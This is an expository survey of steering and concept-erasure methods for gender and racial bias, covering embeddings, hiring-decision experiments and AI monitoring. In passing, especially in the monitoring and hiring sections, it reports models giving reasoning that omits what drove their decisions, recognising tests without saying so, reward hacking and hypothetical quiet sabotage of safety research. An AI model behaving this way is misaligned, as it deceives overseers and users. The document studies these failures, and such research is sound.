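Zou and colleagues also applied the procedure to social bias in Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had tuned extensively for safety and fairness. The model usually refused to answer questions about sensitive subjects. But adding the words "Answer as succinctly as possible" could bring out a biased answer, in which doctors were men and nurses were women. The researchers thought the refusals could give a false impression of fairness. They asked whether fine-tuning, the extra training that produces such refusals, was "eliminating the underlying bias" or "merely concealing it."

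To look for the bias inside the model, they used StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements about gender, profession, race and religion. They put each statement into a prompt that asked how likely it was to be biased, and extracted a direction from the contrast between the two kinds of statement. They kept only the direction from the race statements because they considered the race data better. They subtracted this direction from the activations in the model's intermediate layers while the model wrote its answers.

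The direction came from statements about race, but subtracting it also changed answers about gender and occupation. In one example, the unmodified model wrongly connected "she" with a nurse, but the steered model answered correctly. Zou and colleagues concluded that the direction was "a more unified representation of bias" within the model.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which consists mainly of example answers and one medical test. The direction also differs in kind from the gender direction found in 2016, which runs from "female" to "male". The StereoSet direction runs from anti-stereotyped to stereotyped statements, and the prompt explicitly mentions bias. It may therefore represent something like "people would call this statement biased", which would naturally cover gender too. In that case, subtracting it pushes the model away from text that resembles what people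 call biased, but does not stop the model from using race. This is closer to asking for an unbiased answer than to removing information about race. Developers also can't count on the transfer, since Chand and colleagues later found that correcting one kind of bias often made another worse.

The question about concealment also applies to steering. A caption in the paper describes the steered model's underlying bias as fixed, but an appendix explains that the method only nudges the model's behaviour and leaves the underlying model unchanged. If a developer stops subtracting the direction, the old answers return. Steering may suppress a bias more reliably than fine-tuning does, which would be valuable, but the bias is still in the model's parameters.

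Bias is a small part of the paper. The opening overview lists it with honesty, power-aversion, emotion, memorised text and other subjects, and honesty and power get much more space. Bias is included mainly to show that one method works on many concepts. It is also an everyday example of the problem alignment researchers fear, in which training changes what a model says more than what it would do in slightly different circumstances. Apart from a passage on medicine, the paper contains little about who is harmed by a biased answer, which is where Blodgett and colleagues wanted such work to begin.

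Later alignment work has continued to address bias. Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Representation Engineering Works*, extended the method to a model that describes images. They used the same procedure for honesty and fairness, with a prompt that has a slot for the concept. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists questions that overseers should be able to ask about a model, including whether it treats users differently after inferring something about their identity. The list also covers hidden objectives and deliberately poor performance, so it groups discrimination with other things a model might do without disclosing them.

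### Doubts among alignment researchers

The 2023 paper contains reasons for caution. A detector for immorality responded when a model wrote about threatening children with a firearm, but also when the words "use the gun" appeared in a harmless answer. Zou and colleagues suggested that it might be picking up a phrase often associated with immoral acts, and might not reliably track intent. They also found that a few runs performed much worse than average because the small sample of examples happened to share a superficial feature.

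They compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, gave the most accurate readings, but pushing along its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. Subtracting the vector for "Hate" from the one for "Love", the closest equivalent to subtracting "he" from "she", gave a direction that worked for both reading and steering. Removing that direction caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, which suggests that the model held the same information elsewhere. Mean differences and principal component analysis did well on all three tests (reading, steering and removal).

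Steering, like erasure, needs a comparison with meaningless directions, and *SteerCheck* (2026) sets out a strict way to make it. Researchers first scale every direction, including the meaningless ones, so that each disturbs the model's ordinary output on neutral prompts by the same amount. They then compare the chosen direction with the meaningless ones on the behaviour of interest. They also check whether reversing the direction reverses the effect, and they report results for each model and layer separately. The example answers in the StereoSet experiment do not meet this standard.

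A direction's name can also be a poor guide to what steering with it does. Anthropic's researchers made vectors for emotions by comparing activations on stories about characters who felt them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, steering with positive emotions increased the model's destructive actions and steering with negative ones reduced them. A developer who steered toward positive emotions to make the model safer would therefore have made destructive actions more likely.

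Some researchers have responded to such difficulties by lowering their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to methods it could test on practical problems. The team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complex environments. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in fit that description. Directions, which are among the simplest tools available, remain useful under the new approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complicated methods.

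### How laboratories use directions now

By late 2026, OpenAI was using activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Their low cost is a good reason to put them first. A probe uses activations that the model has already computed and adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas a second language model that checks every exchange can double that cost (*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*). Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, described a similar use in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Its probes detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score by cheating on the task.

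Anthropic uses evidence from a model's internals in its pre-release checks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training, signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, and experiments that suppressed those signs. *Section 4a*, which summarises the card's alignment tests, reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were often active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of this. The tests found no coherent set of hostile goals. Such evidence from activations is close to the benefit claimed in the oversight argument, although an active representation of concealment does not prove that the model intended to conceal anything.

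A newer method translates activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. It also revealed traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. An auditor looking for discrimination could use that result directly. The descriptions are not fully reliable, because the model that writes them can make things up.

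Steering can help auditors too, but the outcome depends heavily on how they do it. In the AuditBench test, researchers train models to have a hidden habit and deny it, then ask an AI investigator to find the habit. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the investigator found about 42% to 44% of the habits without steering, and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original tool for steering towards honesty. With a new honesty direction and a different way of applying it, the investigator found 83% to 91%. An auditor who had tried only the original tool might have concluded that steering doesn't help.

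Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An AI investigator examined the model's internals in each transcript, and a judge model gave the score. A score of 6 or more was meant to show that the awareness had affected a choice. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. Without that information, outside readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results of the other tests.

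Laboratories can also steer models in public use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its system card said the model would give less effective help with building highly capable AI, and listed steering vectors among the methods. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, says users got no notice when this happened. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* calls the policy a serious mistake and says Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours, after strong public criticism. Users whose requests trigger the restriction now see that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, is answering instead.

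## Gender: does erasing the direction remove the bias?

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' corrected embedding without relying on the contrast between "she" and "he" and found that most of the gender information remained.

### What the correction left behind

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had leaned furthest towards "he" or "she" before the correction, 500 on each side, leaving out words that the 2016 team had listed as gendered by meaning. A standard clustering program sorted the corrected vectors into two groups by how close they were to one another. The groups matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the uncorrected vectors. They also trained a nonlinear classifier, which can draw curved boundaries between groups, on 1,000 corrected vectors and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the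 original lean correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the correction and 50% for guessing.

Another debiasing method did no better on the second test. In 2018 Zhao and colleagues trained an embedding from scratch so that most of the gender information would collect in a single number, which a developer could drop. The same kind of classifier scored 96.5% on that embedding.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each word has three numbers. The first is its gender component, and the other two stand for everything else about it.

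| Word | Original | Gender component removed |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.8, 0.1) |
| receptionist | (0.5, 0.7, 0.2) | (0, 0.7, 0.2) |
| captain | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0.1, 0.8) |
| pilot | (−0.5, 0.2, 0.7) | (0, 0.2, 0.7) |

After the removal, all four words score zero for gender. But the distance between "nurse" and "receptionist" stays at 0.14, while the distance between "nurse" and "captain" only falls from 1.41 to 0.99, so "nurse" is still seven times further from "captain" than from "receptionist". A new classifier trained on examples that label "receptionist" as leaning female and "captain" as leaning male will therefore group "nurse" with the female words.

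Gonen and Goldberg also measured a word's bias by the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. Among occupations, the correlation between this share and the word's original lean was 0.75 before the correction and 0.61 after it. Male and female first names also kept their different associations with career and family words. They argue that the gender direction measures a word's gender association well but does not determine it, so a method that targets the direction mostly hides the bias.

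In "Lipstick on a Pig" (2019), Gonen and Goldberg dismissed sexist analogies as "party tricks". They worried more that a program trained on past hiring decisions could favour men by picking up words that tend to go with male applicants, without ever seeing "he" or "she". They predicted this harm but did not build such a program to test for it.

Not all of the remaining clustering is prejudice. The words that leaned most strongly female included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would probably stay close together even in an embedding with no stereotypes, because they concern related subjects. Nurses and receptionists also have things in common besides stereotypes. The experiments show that the correction did not remove the gender information, since it can still be recovered, but they can't show how much of that information a fair system should lack.

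### Erasing until no linear probe works

Both researchers then joined a team that tried to do better. The team's paper, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), proposed iterative nullspace projection. Elazar and colleagues also used this method of repeated probing and erasing in their grammar experiments on BERT, but here the probes predict gender.

In the four-word example, after the first number is removed, a word still leans female if its second number is larger than its third. A second round removes the direction behind that rule, and all four words become (0, 0.45, 0.45). This erases gender along with every other difference between the jobs. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so much more information remains, but removing gender can still remove useful information too.

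Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a widely used embedding. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, the clusters no longer matched gender, and three association tests with male and female names no longer showed a significant difference. They also compared removing ten directions found by training with removing ten taken from word pairs like "she" and "he". Accuracy fell to 54.4% with the trained directions removed, but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked ones removed. People choosing word pairs had evidently missed many of the ways the vectors encode gender.

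Even so, a small neural network recovered gender from the erased vectors 85.0% of the time. The nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used in 2019 did no better than chance on the same vectors, so a researcher who tried only that classifier would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone. The correlation between an occupation's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the remaining correlation is hard to interpret, since "chemist" may be near male-leaning words just because other sciences are.

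Thirty-five rounds were also more than the task needed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection, based on the difference between the two groups' averages, gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and disturbed the rest of the embedding less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then proved exactly when such protection is complete. For two groups, the condition is:

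mean vector of group 1 = mean vector of group 2

This holds exactly when no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower average penalty than one that ignores the vector and gives everyone the same answer.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results, so a group's average score equals the score of its average vector. Two groups with the same average vector therefore get the same average score. The usual penalties for wrong predictions are convex, so varying the scores within a group never gives a lower average penalty than giving everyone the group's average score. Since that average is the same for both groups, the classifier can do no better using the vectors than giving everyone the same score.

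LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the two averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes a single direction in one step.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender when both groups have the same average vector. Suppose two women have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a standard linear probe gives each person a 50% chance of being a woman. But the product of each person's two numbers is 1 for both women and −1 for both men, and a small neural network can learn that rule. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might use information that a linear probe cannot detect. The guarantee also covers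 only the average penalty, not the number of correct answers, so a hand-drawn straight line could still classify three of these four people correctly.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found a consistent trade-off in which stronger erasure tended to leave the vectors less useful.

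In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report a better balance. They train one network to compress a vector into a version that is statistically independent of gender, and a second network to rebuild the original from that version plus the gender label. If the rebuilding works, the compressed version must contain everything except gender. Giving the second network the opposite label also provides a way to steer. Their proof assumes that the rebuilding is perfect and that everything else in the text is unrelated to gender. The second assumption fails for occupations, because many have far more members of one gender, but small departures from it did little damage in their simulations.

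### Does a profession classifier become fairer?

To test Gonen and Goldberg's warning about hiring programs, researchers needed to look for bias in an actual decision. The closest thing they had was Bias in Bios, a set of almost 400,000 short biographies from the web, labelled with the subject's gender and one of 28 professions. A program guesses the profession from each biography, and researchers compare how often it is right for the women and the men in each profession. If it correctly identifies 80% of male surgeons but only 60% of female surgeons, the gap is 0.2. They then combine the gaps for all 28 professions into one number.

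Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT to turn each biography into a vector. Nullspace projection cut the combined gap from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With LEACE, Belrose and colleagues cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lost only two percentage points of accuracy. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. The higher figure is more realistic, because a developer would normally refit the classifier to make it more accurate.

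A proof in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the rebound. It covers cases in which the concept to erase is associated with what the program has to predict. Suppose 80% of the women in a sample are nurses and 20% of the men are. An ideal "nurse score" would be 1 for every nurse and 0 for everybody else. Women would then average 0.8 and men 0.2. That difference alone reveals gender, so LEACE removes it. One way to equalise the averages is to lower every woman's score by 0.6.

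| | Nurses | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ideal score | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Men, ideal score | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Women, after equalising | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Men, after equalising | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The score no longer reveals gender across the whole sample. Among nurses, though, women now score 0.4 and men score 1, so the score reveals the gender of anyone known to be a nurse. The program will also be worse at telling female nurses from men in other jobs, because their scores now differ by only 0.4 instead of 1. He and colleagues proved that if a linear score is still useful for the task and doesn't reveal gender across the whole sample, it must reveal gender within at least one of the task's categories. Bias in Bios measures the gap within professions, where the information about gender remains.

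He and colleagues tested this on images, using 85 pairs of facial attributes and a set of chest X-rays in which the unwanted cue was a chest tube. The erased cue remained readable within categories in every image model they tried. They then changed LEACE to equalise the averages inside each category. Ravfogel and colleagues had done something similar in 2020 by training each round's gender classifier on people from a single profession, which may be why their gap stayed low even though they retrained the profession classifier.

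Erasing gender within categories has its own drawback, since anyone who can read "nurse" from a vector can still infer "probably a woman". Whether that counts as bias depends on the use. A company that shares vectors and wants nobody to infer gender from them would object, while one that only wants to recognize female and male nurses equally well might not. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) takes a view like the second company's, using the example of a program that screens CVs. It proposes a form of erasure that protects the information needed to predict a profession. A proof by He and colleagues shows that such a method must leave some gender information readable within professions.

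### Gender as a stand-in for a cue nobody has labelled

Alignment researchers have used the same biographies for a different purpose. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wanted to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong rule, without using any labelled examples that could reveal the mistake. They were thinking of models that learn from human approval. Such a model may earn the same rewards in training whether it does what the overseer wants or what the overseer will approve of, and the difference might only appear later, on work that people can't check.

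To imitate this, they trained a classifier on only male professors and female nurses, so it could classify every training example correctly by learning either gender or profession. Then they tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

They corrected it with a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each of these directions, called a feature, tends to respond to something a person can recognise. SHIFT has four steps:

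1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
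|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column gives the profession accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups. The final corrected classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues never used a label that separated gender from profession. Their judgement also seems to have helped, because when they instead used gender labels to pick the 55 features with the most influence on gender predictions, overall accuracy was the same but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%.

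Retraining after SHIFT did not make the classifier rely on gender again, even though gender still predicted every training label perfectly. One likely reason is that SHIFT removes features inside the model, before later layers can use them, while the LEACE experiment on biographies edited only the final vector. Marks and colleagues also measured whether the classifier used gender, whereas Gonen and Goldberg had measured whether gender could still be recovered.

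The experiment was easier than it looked. Of the 55 features, 10 came directly after the embedding layer, where an activation reflects little more than the word itself. Researchers who later repeated the work removed only those 10 and reached 85.6% accuracy on profession, with 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. They then deleted pronouns and titles like "Mr" and "Ms" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on an early layer, without the autoencoder. This classifier scored 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining.

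They concluded that the dataset was a poor test, and did not claim that SHIFT was a poor method. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because anyone can list the words that state a person's gender, but no list of words separates what a person wants from what only looks good to them. Success on the biographies is therefore weak evidence that SHIFT would work on the problem it was meant for.

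Fairness researchers had already found that deleting obviously gendered words does not remove the bias on the full dataset. Bias in Bios removed names and pronouns and, using averaged word vectors, still found a correlation of 0.71 between a profession's gap and its share of women. Ravfogel and colleagues left those words in and used nullspace projection to lower the correlation for similar vectors to 0.43. Pronouns may account for most of the difference between biographies of male professors and female nurses, but across 28 professions the classifier evidently uses subtler cues as well.

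### Gender directions in recent models

In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) looked for gender directions in eight open chat models. They asked each model which gender a sentence indicated and scored its answer by subtracting the probability of male words from that of female words. They used these scores, instead of hand labels, to weight the examples from which they built a direction. They then erased each input's component along that direction at a single layer.

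The average size of the score fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A plain difference of means lowered the Llama score only to 0.60. These figures are imperfect measures of bias because about half the sentences in the dataset kept words that state the person's gender, and for those a strong answer is correct. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model losing the ability to report a gender that the sentence states.

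Cyberey and colleagues also tried the direction on new tasks with the small model Qwen-1.8B. They asked the model what job a named person did at a given workplace, with the name as the only gendered word. The names alone moved the activations along the gender direction, and erasing it narrowed most of the largest differences between the jobs the model gave to men and women. On a separate pronoun task, the erasure worked well only after they adjusted for the new task's average activation. Without this adjustment, a developer who reused the direction could have corrected some sentences too little.

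FairSteer, by Li and colleagues, uses a direction that covers several kinds of bias, including gender, and it similarly helped much less on an unfamiliar test. It raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 48.6% to 74.0% on the question set that supplied its training examples. On a different test, which compares a stereotyped sentence with an alternative, it reduced the model's preference for the stereotype only from 70.9% to 69.5%.

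Pushing a model along a gender direction can also replace one problem with another. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, reports that steering made every answer female. The paper does not claim to have reduced bias, because this "replaces one default with another". In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), researchers steered Gemma-3-4B to answer prejudiced statements. Given "Boys are careless", it wrote "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility", so the steering had removed the reference to boys but kept the insult. Five of the 47 outputs the researchers checked failed in this way.

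*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) found that stereotypes can spread between things that have no stated connection. It gave nine models sentences like "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked them to guess the person's gender. Walking past a shop is almost no evidence of gender, yet when the sentence mentioned something stereotypically female, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across male and female stereotypes, the shift was 73% as large as it was for sentences in which the person actually shopped there or took part in the activity.

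Chen and colleagues measured answers and next-word probabilities, so their results don't show which directions carry the effect. But the effect resembles the 2019 finding, in which "nurse" kept its gender association through its neighbours. It also means that a test that varies only the description of a person could miss bias that comes from the rest of the text.

### What each community can use

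Gonen and Goldberg's result matters to anyone who hopes to make a model safer by removing a "deception" direction. A zero reading from a probe along that direction is almost no evidence of success, because the removal guarantees it. Researchers would have to train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited activations and check whether the model still acts on the information. The proof by He and colleagues adds a further difficulty, which is that erasing one kind of information may damage another that is closely associated with it, or leave part of both. For example, a model that has to recognise other people's lies needs information closely associated with deception.

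The findings are more encouraging for monitoring. Gonen and Goldberg accepted that the gender direction was a good indicator of bias in ordinary embeddings. Editing the vectors to score zero on it made it misleading. By the same reasoning, a deception direction remains a good indicator if a laboratory reads it and leaves the activations alone. If the laboratory instead trains the model until the indicator stops detecting deception, the model may end up deceiving in ways the indicator misses.

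Fairness researchers could make more use of the design that Marks and colleagues chose. Testing on people whose gender is not the one usually associated with their profession, and reporting results for the worst-performing group, shows whether a system relies on gender, which clustering its vectors cannot do. Reading features one by one could also help with caste or social class, which many datasets don't label, though the result depends on who reads them. A reviewer who doesn't know that certain surnames signal caste would probably think a feature for those surnames was harmless and leave it in.

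## Hiring decisions: one study presented as discrimination and as hidden reasoning

Guessing a person's profession from a biography is only a proxy for hiring. Karvonen and Marks studied a task much closer to real hiring, deciding whether to interview a candidate. They published the results in June 2025 as a paper about fairness, and a post on the forum LessWrong then presented them to alignment researchers as evidence about chain of thought.

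### Matched résumés, with and without a real employer

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information-technology workers and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé came in several versions that differed only in name, email address and pronouns, which signaled whether the candidate was Black or White and male or female. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates on the same résumés. In a separate test, they removed the personal details and added a line about the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory).

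Earlier studies had used short, generic prompts and found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions: a brief reminder of the law, a warning against discriminating for or against historically disadvantaged groups, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a long statement about equal opportunity. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding the name of a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and the description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

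With generic prompts, the average racial gap in the four open models was about two percentage points or less. With Meta's details added, it reached almost 12 points in Mistral Small 24B, which recommended interviews for 45.5% of Black candidates and 33.9% of White ones. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of six to nine points. Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

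No instruction worked in every case. The warning against discrimination in either direction left a racial gap of 4 points in Mistral but 11 points in Gemini. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer cut Gemini's average gap from about 8 points to almost nothing, but the demand for the top 10% brought it back to 7. An employer who changed a sentence in a tested prompt could therefore no longer rely on the test.

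### Moving race and gender to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations instead of the prompt. Their method is the midpoint version of erasure with one addition, called whitening, and has four steps:

1. Run the model on short, invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, taken from an earlier study. Record the activations at every layer, and average them for each group.
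2. Take the difference between the averages and whiten it, which means dividing each number by its standard deviation, a measure of how much that number usually varies. Rescale the result to length one.
3. Score both group averages along this direction and find the midpoint.
4. While the model reads a résumé, shift the activation of every token at every layer so that it scores exactly the midpoint.

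The last step is:

new activation = activation − (score − midpoint) × direction

Suppose one group averages (3, 1) and the other (0, 0), and the standard deviations of the two numbers are 5 and 1.25. Dividing each number in (3, 1) by its standard deviation gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which already has length one. Without whitening, the direction would depend mostly on the first number, which varies a lot for other reasons. The two averages score 2.6 and 0 along this direction, so the midpoint is 1.3. An activation of (2.5, 1) scores 2.3, which is 1 above the midpoint, so the method subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.9, 0.2). The researchers do this for race and gender together.

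Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. This is a strong result because the directions came from invented scenarios but were tested on real résumés. Directions learned partly from names also removed most of the gap between colleges, which had averaged up to 7.6 points. Karvonen and Marks take this as their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. The directions may also partly represent social class, which both names and colleges can signal.

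The table gives interview rates with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | White candidates, before and after | Black candidates, before and after | MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5%, 79.5% | 80.7%, 79.1% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2%, 86.5% | 85.1%, 86.9% | −1.1 |
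| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3%, 66.9% | 58.6%, 67.1% | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9%, 33.2% | 45.5%, 32.7% | −0.1 |

The gaps closed in different ways. Mistral became stricter with Black candidates and hardly changed for White ones. Gemma-3 12B became more lenient with everyone, and ended up accepting White candidates more often than it had previously accepted Black ones. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that cannot be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B, because correcting the bias alone would not have raised the favoured group's acceptance rate by more than eight points. An employer would want to know which extra candidates the model was now accepting.

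Averaging also hides some of the remaining bias. After the intervention, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. These gaps mostly cancel in the average, but a real employer would use only one instruction. With about 220 applications per group, some of this variation may be chance.

The method needs access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks used it only on the four open models. An employer who rents GPT-4o could not apply it without OpenAI's help. Karvonen and Marks also compared the method only with instructions in the prompt. The LessWrong post suggested that fine-tuning would need a specialised dataset and might not carry over to new situations, but when a reader asked, the reply was that nobody had tested this. Fine-tuning on the invented scenarios would probably have taught the models little, because they already showed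 no bias on them. A fair comparison with fine-tuning would need harder training examples. The study shows only that changing activations worked better than prompt instructions.

### What the written reasoning left out

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether a person reading the models' reasoning would have noticed the bias. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the explanations from conditions with a clear gap. Neither check found an explanation that mentioned race or gender as a factor.

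The researchers looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which developers had trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and it never acknowledged either in its reasoning. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé, which described a long career in military IT. It noted the same weaknesses in both, including a lack of recent technology, but judged her skills transferable and doubted that he belonged in the top tier.

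This is a clear case of unfaithful chain of thought, since the stated reasons cannot explain why the decision changed. But it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. Screening decisions are easy enough that a model can make them without writing out any steps, and the explanation may simply justify a preference that the model cannot report. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on tasks that a model can't solve without it.

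The researchers also looked for signs of the bias inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder to trace which features affected the decision. When the models wrote out reasoning, the researchers could find features related to race and gender more easily by tracing back from a late layer than from the final answer. The models may therefore have processed this information without expressing it. The researchers treated this result as exploratory because they examined few models and could have run the analysis in many ways.

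Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, came closest to repeating this part of the study. They gave seven models résumés from the same dataset and had another language model propose attributes that might affect decisions. They then added or removed each attribute, looking for those that changed decisions but were cited in the reasoning in at most 30% of the changed cases. Five models had gender gaps that met this test, all favouring women, and five had racial gaps, all favouring Black-sounding names, with gaps of about three to five points. They also found that QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it, an influence nobody had proposed in advance.

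The models' reasoning left out influential attributes less consistently than in the 2025 study. Many attributes that changed decisions failed the test because the reasoning mentioned them, although the automatic judge tended to overcount mentions. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Readers can therefore learn more about bias from the written reasoning of some models than others.

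By late 2026, developers still relied on monitoring models' written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that monitoring written reasoning would become harder as models grew more capable.

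### The same results for two audiences

The paper and the LessWrong post report the same experiments with different emphases:

| | Paper | LessWrong post |
|---|---|---|
| Comes first | Instructions against bias fail in realistic settings | Written reasoning shows no trace of a real bias |
| Harm | Candidates lose interviews because of race or gender | People reading a model's reasoning miss what drove its decision |
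| Changing activations | The proposed remedy | Tangential to the main result, but a practical success for interpretability |
| Advice | Test models in realistic settings and consider changing their activations | Use hiring to study faithfulness, and expect monitoring to miss some failures |

Each version also addresses the other's concern. The paper lists the failure of chain-of-thought monitoring as its second contribution, and the post mentions that many companies already screen résumés with language models. The post, however, treats hiring mainly as a convenient example. Most earlier tests of faithfulness planted a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned relying on it. It often did. The hiring experiments used no planted hints, and the post reports that more than 1,000 responses contained no trace of the bias.

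The post then applies this to more dangerous behaviour. A model planning to escape from a data centre might have to write out its plan, where a monitor could catch it. But a model helping with safety research might be able to quietly choose poor settings for an experiment with no more written reasoning than it needs to reject a résumé. The comparison is plausible, but the hiring experiments do not test it, and spoiling an experiment unnoticed may take more planning than preferring one candidate.

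The two audiences would also accept different solutions. If a developer removes the racial gap, candidates are better off even if the model's explanations remain just as unreliable. An alignment researcher would still worry about influences that nobody thought to remove, such as the preference for Spanish speakers. Grok's reasoning, by contrast, is more open, which helps an auditor, but Arcuschin and colleagues stress that its biases still exist. That openness helps a rejected candidate only if somebody reads the reasoning and acts on it.

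### A failure, or what the developers wanted?

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether this bias was a failure. One argued that AI companies are criticized mostly for models that disadvantage women and minorities, so a bias in favor of these groups that the model never mentions might suit the companies well. This reader did not think the companies had planned the bias, but saw little reason for them to fix it. If the bias does suit the companies, hiring would be a poor example of a model defying its developers.

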